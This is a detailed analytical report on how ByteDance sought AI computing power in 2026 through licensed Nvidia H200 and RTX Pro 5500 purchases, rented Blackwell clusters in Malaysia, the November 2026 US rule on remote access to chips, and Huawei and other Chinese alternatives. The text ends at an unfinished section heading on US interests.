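On 5 November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. Two people familiar with the matter gave the figure. The Chinese government had let some chips in but had still not approved imports in large volumes. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Nvidia and the two Chinese ministries that Reuters approached did not respond to requests for comment.

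At $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $12 billion, not far below the $14.3 billion of ByteDance's whole Nvidia plan. Running them all would take about 750 megawatts, not counting cooling. That would have added more than 7% to Hong Kong's peak electricity demand of roughly 10 gigawatts.

Reuters did not say who owned the chips or how many of them were meant for ByteDance.

### Nvidia stops shipping

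On 17 November Nvidia reported its results for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, the finance chief, had become interim chief executive the week before, after Jensen Huang resigned. She said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She also said "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China", and that Nvidia's sales forecast included no such sales.

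The $2.4 billion was far more than the $50 million or so of H20s that Nvidia had sold in the same quarter of 2025. But it was only about 16 billion yuan, so all of Nvidia's licensed Chinese customers together had bought about a sixth of the 100 billion yuan of chips that ByteDance alone had reportedly planned to buy in 2026.

Kress did not explain why the shipments had stopped or whether they might resume. Several developments around the same time could have contributed, though none is known to be the reason. The Chinese government was still refusing large imports, so there was little point in sending more chips to Hong Kong. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) noted that Nvidia's sales to China were also under closer scrutiny after allegations about Huang's personal life. The Chinese business magazine Caixin, in *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026),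 saw the new management as clearly more cautious about China. Nvidia's board had also just set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

Kress was speaking about new shipments. If the Chinese government changed its mind, chips already in Hong Kong could presumably still go to the mainland, but ByteDance does not seem to have been counting on that. On 2 December, four people told Reuters that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

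### Figures that do not fit together

The numbers for licences, sales and storage are hard to reconcile. The table converts Nvidia's $2.4 billion into a number of chips, using the lowest and highest prices reported in December 2025.

| What the figure covers | H200s | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| US licences for all Chinese buyers by 11 May | 579,868 | BIS records |
| Imports that Chinese officials might allow | fewer than 200,000 | The Information, July |
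| Sales in the quarter to 25 October, at $20,000 each | about 120,000 | Reuters |
| The same sales at $27,000 each | about 89,000 | Reuters |
| In storage in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| Delivered to ByteDance on the mainland by August | about 10,000 | Reuters |

The licences are the smaller problem. The 600,000 chips in storage, together with those already on the mainland, exceed the number that BIS had licensed by May. But BIS later approved more buyers, including three in July. If it also raised large companies' allowances from 75,000 to 100,000 chips, as press reports in August might suggest, the licences would cover all of these chips.

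The sales figure is much harder to reconcile with the storage figure. Kessler said in mid-July that very few H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, so almost the whole stock must have arrived in the following 16 weeks. Nvidia's quarter covers 13 of those weeks. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips in that quarter, it would have averaged $4,000 per chip, a fifth of the lowest reported price. If it sold 120,000 at that lowest price, the other 480,000 would have had to arrive in the remaining three weeks or so, partly before the quarter began and partly after it ended.

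Accounting may explain the difference. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, not when they leave the factory. If Nvidia or a distributor acting for it still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong, Nvidia would not yet have recorded them as sales. It would then be holding billions of dollars' worth of chips with no certain buyer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when the US blocked the H20 in 2025, and a similar charge for H200s in its next accounts would support this explanation.

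The 600,000 may instead be the number of chips that companies were allowed to buy, which somebody passed on as the number waiting in a warehouse to enter. It is close to the number that the US had licensed. Nvidia may also have booked some of the sales under server makers in other countries, although Kress described the products as sold "to China", which makes this less likely.

Nvidia's figure is the most reliable of these, because the company gave it to investors and is legally accountable for it. It also fits the reported deliveries. If five companies had received 10,000 chips each, 70,000 of the 120,000 would be left for smaller buyers and storage. Some of the $2.4 billion may have paid for other Hopper products, in which case the total would be below 120,000. A stock of chips in Hong Kong is quite believable, since regulators had told companies to keep them there. But its reported size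 comes from two anonymous people, and nobody has explained how it could be five times the number Nvidia sold.

### The RTX Pro 5500

While the H200s were held up, ByteDance ordered a weaker Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500. This workstation graphics card, launched in September 2026, complies with US export limits, so Nvidia can sell it to China without the conditions that apply to the H200.

In late September the Chinese government signalled that it could allow some companies to buy the card, according to two people cited by Liu in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*. A year earlier it had in effect blacklisted a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D. Liu linked the change to a shortage of computing power for running chatbots and agents. Officials had earlier wanted companies to use Chinese processors for this work. If Liu is right, the shortage had become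 serious enough for officials to relax that preference too.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of the cards at about $11,400 each, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Reuters did not break down the total by company. An equal share for ByteDance would be nearly $12 billion, more than four-fifths of the 100 billion yuan it reportedly planned to spend on Nvidia chips.

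This time the limit was Nvidia's production. Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million cards by October, but one source said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million in 2027 for the whole world. Another said Nvidia's partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested. If ByteDance had ordered a million cards, at that rate it would get 50,000 to 100,000, worth $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion, or three to six times the value of its H200s.

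A later, much lower estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* would leave ByteDance with about 10,000 cards on the same assumption, though it may cover a shorter period.

The orders probably overstate what the companies need, because customers who expect to receive a tenth of an order have a reason to ask for ten times as much. By early December, Chinese orders had passed 10 million units, according to *중, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026), citing The Information. Nvidia planned to make 6 million over the next one to two years, which roughly matches the earlier estimate of 3 million a year.

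The card may be useful for training AI models as well as running chatbots. According to three people cited by Liu in *Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training*, ByteDance and other Chinese companies recently found that they could do this by connecting large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips. So far the evidence comes from early tests, and 정 reported that the method works for small models. The cards have less memory than data-centre chips and process data more slowly, so a company needs more of them for the same job and pays more for electricity.

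## Could ByteDance use Nvidia chips outside China instead?

Until November 2026, ByteDance could lawfully rent newer Nvidia chips abroad than anyone could ship to it in China. In its largest known deal, a cloud company in Malaysia planned to rent it 36,000 B200s, which together have about 9% more computing power than the 75,000 H200s covered by its US licence. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a US licence for arrangements of that size, but those already serving ByteDance have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

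### Why the location of a chip mattered

A company can use a chip without taking delivery of it. ByteDance's engineers in Beijing could send data and programs to a data centre in Malaysia, run the programs on the chips there, and get the results back over the network. BIS had long held that US export controls did not cover selling this kind of remote computing through a cloud. It gave that advice in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

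In November 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the delivery address was elsewhere. A ByteDance unit in Singapore therefore couldn't buy B200s without one.

In January 2025 the Biden administration folded this requirement into a wider rule on AI chips, and that May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the wider rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes how this left sellers unsure whether the original requirement still applied. BIS resolved the uncertainty only in May 2026, with guidance that the 2023 requirement remained in force, including for deliveries to Malaysia and Singapore, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. Some sellers may have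 supplied Chinese-owned companies abroad in the meantime, believing they needed no licence. There is no public evidence that ByteDance was one of the buyers.

ByteDance could use chips abroad more easily for training models than for running Doubao, its chatbot for Chinese users. Engineers can copy the training text to a foreign data centre once and then train on it for weeks. Running Doubao there would mean constantly sending users' messages out of China, and Chinese law restricts the export of personal data.

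### Who owns the chips

ByteDance could get computing power abroad in several ways, and the US rules treated them differently.

| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | US licence needed before November 2026? | Reported example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips from a cloud company | The cloud company | No, if the company was not Chinese and the chips were in a country such as Malaysia | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia |
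| Leasing space in a data centre | Whoever installs the servers | Yes, if ByteDance owned the chips | Probably DayOne, Malaysia |
| Building a site through a foreign unit | The ByteDance unit | Yes | TikTok System (Thailand) |

Only the first arrangement gave ByteDance easy access to Blackwell chips. It also kept their cost out of ByteDance's capital budget. ByteDance could still use a partner's chips in a leased building, so the name on the lease doesn't show who bought them.

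### What ByteDance has abroad

By late 2025 ByteDance was spending billions of dollars on overseas leases. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were training models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026), an article from the Korean news site iNews24.

The best-documented deal is in Malaysia, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 12 March 2026. Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company, was to buy 500 racks of 72 B200s each from the server maker Aivres, and would own and run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Nvidia had no objection, provided the cluster complied with US export controls. Reuters put the likely cost at more than $2.5 billion and reported that ByteDance wanted the chips for AI research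 outside China and to meet growing demand from customers worldwide.

The 36,000 B200s could train the earlier example's model with 100 billion weights in about four days, while the 10,000 H200s that had reached ByteDance in mainland China by August would need 35 days. The Malaysian cluster would therefore be far more useful to ByteDance for training than all the chips it was able to import under its H200 licence.

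But this was still a plan in March. Aolani then had about $100 million of hardware in operation, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*, so the plan required it to expand about 25-fold. It is not known how many of the 500 racks were running by November. The Decoder also mentioned talks about more chips in Indonesia, but gave no quantity.

ByteDance probably has a large presence in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, through the data centre company DayOne. 황 reported that a single customer provided 69% of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that Reuters presumed the customer was ByteDance. The figure measures data centre revenue, so it is weak evidence of how many chips the data centres hold or what type they are.

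The largest project by value is in Thailand. In May 2026 the country's Board of Investment approved a plan by TikTok System (Thailand) to invest 842 billion baht (about $25 billion) in servers and data storage in and around Bangkok, according to TechNode's *TikTok wins approval for $25 billion Thailand data center expansion* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that ByteDance had earlier committed $3.8 billion to Thai data centres, then raised this to $8.8 billion over five years. The new investment is bigger than ByteDance's preliminary capital budget for 2026, so it presumably covers several years.

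In Europe, TikTok has a $1.2 billion data centre project in Finland, and CnTechPost's *TikTok wins approval for $26 billion data center expansion in Thailand* (2026) mentions investments of several billion euros there in April 2026.

The Thai and Finnish money can't be counted as spending on Nvidia chips. TikTok needs many ordinary servers to store and deliver videos, and any advanced Nvidia chips for its own units would have required a licence. It is not known how many AI chips either project will include.

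### Did the 100 billion yuan include chips abroad?

The December 2025 reports do not make clear whether the 100 billion yuan included chips for use outside China. The 85 billion yuan reported for 2025 probably included a lot of computing abroad, so if the 100 billion covered the same kinds of spending, it would have included overseas chips too. But the plan depended on the H200, and the January 2026 rule made that chip easier to buy only for use in China or Macau.

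The 2023 licence requirement also suggests that the money was mainly for chips in China. Because of that requirement, ByteDance probably got most of its access to advanced Nvidia chips abroad by renting chips that companies like Aolani had bought. If the 100 billion yuan was capital spending, as The American Bazaar described it, it excluded that rent, and the Malaysian cluster was a separate expense.

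### What the November 2026 rule covers

The new rule, which BIS announced on 16 November, was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, which was very unusual according to an expert quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). In January the House of Representatives had already voted 369 to 22 for a bill to limit adversaries' remote access, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

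The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two licence requirements that matter to ByteDance. One is based on who will use the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes indirect access, so ByteDance could not avoid the requirement by renting through an intermediary.

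"Significant" means a total of more than 12 million TPP. That is a low limit for AI work. 333 B200s, 757 H200s or 85 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would each fall just under it. The capacity of linked data centres is combined if they share work and data as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The requirement also applies if the use changes after delivery. If a Malaysian operator bought chips for a Japanese customer and later wanted to rent them to ByteDance, it would need a licence first. BIS reviews applications case by case.

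The other requirement depends on the destination. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. An earlier draft also included Norway and South Africa, according to a report by The Information that 황 cited. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if their suppliers meet reporting requirements. The exemption covers only the destination requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a licence to put new chips into a data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance.

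Chip exporters and data centres must also find out who their customers are, including whether a Chinese company owns or controls them directly or indirectly. "Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking.

The licence requirement for remote access does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The software that chooses videos for TikTok users is such a system, so ByteDance should be able to keep renting chips for it. This exception would not cover chatbots, video generators or the training of large language models. Since the same chips can do all of these jobs, an operator would need a way to check what ByteDance runs on them.

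### When each part takes effect

The rule took effect when the government published it in the Federal Register on 19 November. New shipments to the five countries, and to data centres that serve Chinese companies above the limit, have needed a licence since then. Some shipments already on their way had a further 30 days. Press accounts differ on the starting date. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says the rule takes effect in 90 days, but that grace period covers only existing services.

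A data centre that was already providing significant computing power to a Chinese company has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise, according to the text, it may "face future export restrictions". The operator could then lose its supply of new chips, which is a serious threat to a cloud company that has to keep buying from Nvidia, but the wording does not require it to switch off the chips it already has.

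BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still change the rule before the grace period ends.

### How the rule applies to the Malaysian cluster

ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing, so it is a covered customer even if a Singapore subsidiary signs the contract. The B200 is a covered chip. The 36,000 B200s have a total TPP of about 1.3 billion, which is 108 times the limit. Five of the 500 racks would exceed it.

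The exception could apply if ByteDance rented the whole cluster to recommend videos. But the Wall Street Journal's sources described AI research and services for customers, so Aolani should assume it needs a licence.

Aolani has until 17 February for racks that were already serving ByteDance before 19 November. Racks that had not yet arrived need a licence before anyone ships them, both because they are going to Malaysia and because ByteDance will use them. Aolani is not American, so it cannot use the exemption from the destination requirement. ByteDance would depend on its suppliers to apply for these licences.

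If BIS refused, Aolani could still rent ByteDance up to 333 B200s, less than 1% of the cluster. Training the earlier example model on those would take about 15 months instead of four days. ByteDance could try to spread its work over many small providers, but it would need more than 100 data centres, each under the limit, to match the planned cluster. It could not connect them to train one large model, because they would then count as linked.

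Moving to another country would help only a little. In Finland, for example, the destination requirement does not apply, but the remote-access requirement does. If ByteDance owned the chips there, its supplier would need a licence under the 2023 requirement, even for a purchase below the new limit.

### Objections from host countries and industry

Malaysia has the most to lose from the rule. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reported that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, said the rule would reduce demand for AI computing at existing and new data centres in South-East Asia. Shares in MN Holdings, one of several Malaysian companies tied to the industry, fell by as much as 19% on 17 November,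 according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

Lenders are also exposed, because data centre companies often borrow against long contracts with a few large customers. DayOne had raised another $3.67 billion for its Johor sites only in October. If ByteDance is its largest customer and cannot get chips for the buildings, DayOne may struggle to renew those contracts on the same terms. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reported that investors and lenders were reassessing the risks in Johor and across the sector.

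However, the rule requires licences and does not ban the business. American companies can keep building in the five countries, and operators with many kinds of customers can replace some of the Chinese demand. That does little to help a company that depends on one Chinese tenant. Host governments also have a strong reason to cooperate, because BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter limits on chips on countries that tolerate evasion.

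So far Malaysia and Singapore have cooperated. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply, and a week later his government was preparing guidance for operators (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Singapore said it was consulting affected companies and did not condone using links to the country to evade other countries' export laws (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*).

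Industry also has a legal complaint. Morrison Foerster says the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier data centre deals with Chinese users are contestable. Operators had relied on BIS's own advice that the export rules didn't cover cloud computing, so it would be harsh to penalise them for deals made before November. BIS has a better case for applying the rule to future deals. It describes the rule as "a logical extension" of the existing controls, because ByteDance can train the same model on a B200 in Malaysia as on one in Beijing.

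Suppliers have already gone further than the rule requires. On 26 November CNBC reported that sellers of Nvidia chips had told specialised cloud companies they would get no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). If sellers hold to that, ByteDance could find it hard to rent new Nvidia chips even for uses that need no licence, such as recommending videos.

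## What chips did ByteDance turn to besides Nvidia's?

ByteDance turned mainly to Huawei. It reportedly planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. It also bought from smaller Chinese makers and designed its own chip, and AMD had a US licence to supply ByteDance. Judging by reported prices and quantities, Huawei's chips could have replaced perhaps 15% to 50% of the computing speed of the missing H200s in 2026. They were better suited to running models than to training them.

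### Huawei's Ascend chips

According to the Chinese report that TechNode relayed in December 2025, ByteDance planned to buy Huawei chips because the halt to H20 sales that April had left it short of computing power, and use of Doubao and Volcano Engine was growing fast. The first order was worth tens of billions of yuan, and Huawei was due to start delivering soon.

In 2024 ByteDance ordered more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips but had received only 30% of them when Reuters reported on the purchase, according to Wccftech's *ByteDance Reportedly Acquires 100,000 of Huawei’s Ascend 910B AI Chips*. Huawei then struggled to sell the next model, the 910C, to large private technology companies.

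The Ascend 950PR was more popular. In March 2026, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that customer tests had gone well and that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to place orders, The Standard reported. The 950PR has only slightly more raw computing power than the 910C, but it responds faster and works better with software written for Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 in 2026, with full-scale shipments starting in the second half of the year. It planned to charge around 50,000 yuan (about $7,200) per card.

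At that price, 40 billion yuan would buy 800,000 cards, more than Huawei planned to ship to all its customers. Prices later rose by about 20%, according to The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue*. At the higher price, the same amount would buy about 667,000 cards, still nearly 90% of Huawei's planned shipments. The 40 billion yuan may have included servers and other Ascend models, or deliveries running into 2027.

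Huawei's revenue forecast raises the same doubt. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected roughly $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. ByteDance's planned $5.6 billion would be 47% of that. DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of another Ascend model, the 950DT, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The Deep Dive wrote that ByteDance had "committed" the $5.6 billion, but this looks like the December plan repeated in firmer language.

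In May 2026 Feng reported that ByteDance had allocated a larger share of its budget to domestic chips, both to reduce geopolitical risk and to follow the government's call to use them. Feng gave no figure. If the Huawei purchase was ByteDance's whole domestic chip budget in December, it was 25% of the 160 billion yuan total. A larger share of the new 200 billion yuan budget would be more than 50 billion yuan.

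### Smaller Chinese suppliers

Cambricon was already a major supplier to ByteDance by June 2026, although the size of its sales is unknown. Reuters' *ByteDance to purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX* (2026) reported that ByteDance was then negotiating with a third company, Iluvatar CoreX of Shanghai. Sources expected Iluvatar to ship ByteDance at least 50,000 chips that year, mostly for running models. Three days later, Liu (2026) reported in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* that ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar processors at a favourable price.

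The deal was large for Iluvatar, which the broker Huatai Securities expected to ship a little over 100,000 chips in all of 2026, but small for ByteDance. Huatai put the average price of Iluvatar's inference chips at 12,000 yuan, so 50,000 would cost about 600 million yuan, or 1.5% of ByteDance's planned spending on Huawei chips. ByteDance was also considering chips from Baidu, its competitor in AI, and talking to other small makers. The volumes were too low to replace Nvidia's chips, but such deals may have given ByteDance bargaining power and a wider choice of suppliers.

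### ByteDance's own chip

ByteDance began hiring chip staff in earnest in 2022, and by late 2025 its design unit employed around 1,000 people. The unit had made progress in taping out a processor that matched the performance of Nvidia's H20 at a lower cost, according to The American Bazaar. Tape-out is when designers send a finished design to a factory. Samples usually come back a few months later, and mass production follows only if they work.

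In February 2026, *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (Mo, Potkin and Pan, 2026) described an inference chip code-named SeedChip. ByteDance expected samples by the end of March and planned to make at least 100,000 chips in 2026, later increasing production to as many as 350,000. The timing suggests that SeedChip is the processor compared with the H20, though neither article identifies it as such.

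ByteDance wanted Samsung to manufacture SeedChip. The companies' talks also covered supplies of memory chips, which Samsung makes and which were extremely scarce. An earlier plan, reported in 2024, was to design a chip with the American company Broadcom and have TSMC make it. ByteDance called the information about SeedChip inaccurate but did not say what was wrong, and Samsung declined to comment.

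It is unclear whether Samsung agreed to make the chip or whether ByteDance has started using it. Chen (2026) noted in June, in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*, that the company had never publicly disclosed its progress in chip design. According to 凤凰网科技, the sources for Reuters' December report on 2027 budgets said ByteDance might spend more on its own chips, so the project seems to be continuing.

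Since late 2025, ByteDance has used another chip of its own design, an ordinary processor (CPU). CPUs coordinate the work of AI agents but can't replace accelerators. Chen reported that the American chipmaker Qualcomm was helping with the next version, which should reach mass production in the second half of 2027.

Qualcomm was also in talks to design custom AI chips for ByteDance, according to Constantin's *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* (2026). RYT9's *Qualcomm เจรจาออกแบบชิปเฉพาะให้ ByteDance* (2026), a Thai summary of the Reuters report, reported that the companies had not reached an agreement and that the chips might include video processors. The companies aimed to start commercial production by the end of 2026. TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026) reported that in October ByteDance was in advanced talks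 to buy custom data-centre chips from MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for smartphone chips. They had not reached a final deal by then, so MediaTek was unlikely to deliver many chips that year.

### AMD's MI325X

AMD is not known to have delivered any of the 75,000 MI325X chips that the US government licensed for ByteDance. In May, the licence records listed the sale as approved but not shipped, and the later reports of deliveries to ByteDance concerned H200s. Like the H200s, AMD's chips needed Chinese import approval.

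### How the chips compare with the H200

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The table's figures for both come from the research group Epoch AI. The last column assumes ByteDance's chip matches the H20 in every respect, which the reports don't establish.

| | H200 | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | ByteDance's own chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | about 1,000 trillion | about 1,000 trillion | about 296 trillion |
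| Memory | 141 GB | 128 GB | 96 or 144 GB | about 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | about 4.0 TB/s |
| Supply in 2026 | 75,000 licensed for ByteDance, about 10,000 delivered by August | 750,000 planned for all buyers | about 320,000 estimated for all buyers | 100,000 planned |

Both Ascends have about half the H200's computing speed, but the 950PR has only a third of the H200's memory bandwidth. Huawei designed the 950PR for "prefill", the processing of the user's input, where slow memory matters less. A 950PR would take at least 1.4 seconds to process the 10,000-token document in the earlier example, compared with 0.7 for an H200 and 4.7 for an H20.

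The 950PR is much slower at generating the answer. Reading 70 GB of weights at 1.6 TB/s takes about 44 milliseconds, so a single user would get at most 23 tokens per second, compared with 69 on an H200. The 950DT has faster memory and could reach 57, the same as an H20. A company could use 950PRs for the input and 950DTs for the output, but the 950DT was not due until the last quarter of 2026.

At 50,000 yuan, the 950PR provides about 40% more 8-bit computing per dollar than an H200 at $20,000. However, a buyer needs about twice as many chips to get the same computing power, plus the extra servers and network equipment.

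### Why running models is easier to move than training

To move a finished model to another maker's chip, ByteDance's engineers have to adapt a limited set of operations and check that the model's answers are still good. They can concentrate on the few operations that take the most time. DeepSeek did this for the Ascend 950, and in November 2026 its improved version of one such operation reached about 98.5% of the chip's maximum speed during prefill, Yicai reported. If a server fails, ByteDance can send its users to another one.

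Training uses more kinds of operations because the software also has to adjust the weights. Engineers have to keep adapting the code as researchers change the model and the training method. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, is far less mature. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

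The connections between chips matter more in training too. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, and a larger system due in late 2026 joins up to 8,192, while Nvidia's fastest links connect 72 Blackwell chips in a rack. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, but Huawei's larger system can't guarantee this because data going to a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Good software can keep most of the traffic between nearby chips, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

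Reliability also gets harder to maintain as the number of chips grows. Suppose each chip, including its connections, has a fault once every five years on average. A chatbot server with eight chips would then have a fault about every seven and a half months. A training run on 10,000 chips would have one about every four and a half hours, and each could force the engineers to go back to the last saved copy of the model. If another maker's chips had twice as many faults, those intervals would halve. If those chips were also half as fast, the customer would need twice as many, which would halve the intervals again.

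Training on Chinese chips is still possible. In December 2026 Zhu Wenjia, a manager at Seed, ByteDance's AI research team, said the team had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, according to 东方财富网's *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑* (2026). Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training. ByteDance released Seed-OSS in 2025, although Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026) reads as if the training had just happened.

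Zhu did not name the chips. ByteDance bought almost nothing from Huawei in 2025, so the chips may have been 910Bs it ordered in 2024, reportedly to train a new model. Zhu expected the experience to help with larger training runs on the next generation of Chinese chips, and said domestic chips "may" become a key support for large-scale training. That suggests ByteDance did not yet rely on them for its biggest models.

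### What limits Chinese production

Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it prints fine patterns in several passes, which slows production and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin, according to Epoch AI.

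Defects also make large chips expensive. If they occur at random, the share of working chips falls exponentially with the chip's area. With one defect per five square centimetres, for instance, about 26% of pieces of silicon measuring 665 square millimetres would work, compared with 45% of those measuring 400. Huawei's 910C contains two pieces of roughly the larger size, while its Ascend 950 contains two of roughly the smaller size. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the 950's pieces smaller for this reason.

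Memory was the tighter limit in 2026. Chinese companies had stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory before the US restricted it in December 2024, but that stock was running out. ChangXin, China's largest memory maker, was only beginning to produce its own in volume. Epoch AI estimates that domestic high-bandwidth memory would be enough for 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026. The 950PR avoids this shortage by using slower, more plentiful memory.

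Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, using these sources, stockpiles and some smuggled memory. Together, the chips would have as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s or H200s, which are equally fast. That is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia would produce.

Another shortage affects packaging substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of a server. Wang (2026) reported in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* that ByteDance was competing with Huawei and others for substrates and was preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on them by 2030. That would match the whole Nvidia plan for just one component, so the figure needs better support.

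ByteDance can avoid SMIC by having its own chip made abroad, but this again exposes it to US rules. New restrictions limit Chinese designers' use of advanced processes at Samsung and TSMC, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网. TSMC had already paused some advanced orders from Chinese designers by November, according to 匆匆研报观察, a Chinese market commentator citing Reuters. It is not known whether SeedChip was affected.

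### How much of the missing Nvidia supply could they replace?

ByteDance could have bought 529,000 to 715,000 H200s with the full 100 billion yuan. About 10,000 had reached the mainland by August, 519,000 to 705,000 fewer. The table converts chips from the other sources into H200 equivalents. For Huawei, it uses the 950PR at 60,000 yuan, and for AMD, it uses the upper limits in the January 2026 export rule.

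| Assumption | Chips | Equivalent in H200s, by computing speed | Equivalent in H200s, by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei delivers the full 40 billion yuan | 667,000 | 337,000 | 222,000 |
| Huawei delivers 30%, as in 2024 | 200,000 | 101,000 | 67,000 |
| ByteDance makes 100,000 chips equal to the H20 | 100,000 | 15,000 | 83,000 |
| AMD delivers every licensed chip | 75,000 | up to 99,000 | up to 102,000 |

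Full delivery from Huawei would cover 48% to 65% of the gap in computing speed, but it would take 38% of Huawei's output, as estimated by Epoch AI. Large shipments of the 950PR began only in the second half of the year, and Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek also wanted Ascend chips. If Huawei delivered only 30% of the chips, they would cover 14% to 19% of the gap. The true figure is probably in between, and the useful amount would be lower still until engineers had tuned ByteDance's software for the new chips.

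ByteDance's own chip would add little computing power but a good deal of memory bandwidth, which is what a chatbot needs to write answers. If ByteDance really made 100,000 of them, they could be more useful for Doubao than their computing speed suggests. The Iluvatar chips would add very little, and the Cambricon chips' contribution can't be estimated without knowing how many ByteDance bought.

On the narrower reading of the Nvidia plan, only 15 billion yuan depended on the H200, which left a gap of 69,000 to 97,000 chips. Even 30% of the Huawei order would have matched those chips in computing speed.

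ByteDance was already planning the Huawei purchase when the South China Morning Post described the Nvidia plan. It seems to have wanted both, so most of the Ascends would have added to the H200s rather than replaced them. Only purchases beyond ByteDance's December plans made up for missing Nvidia chips. The only evidence of how large those purchases were is Feng's report of a larger domestic share, which gives no figure.

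## Is it in the United States' interest to sell ByteDance these chips?

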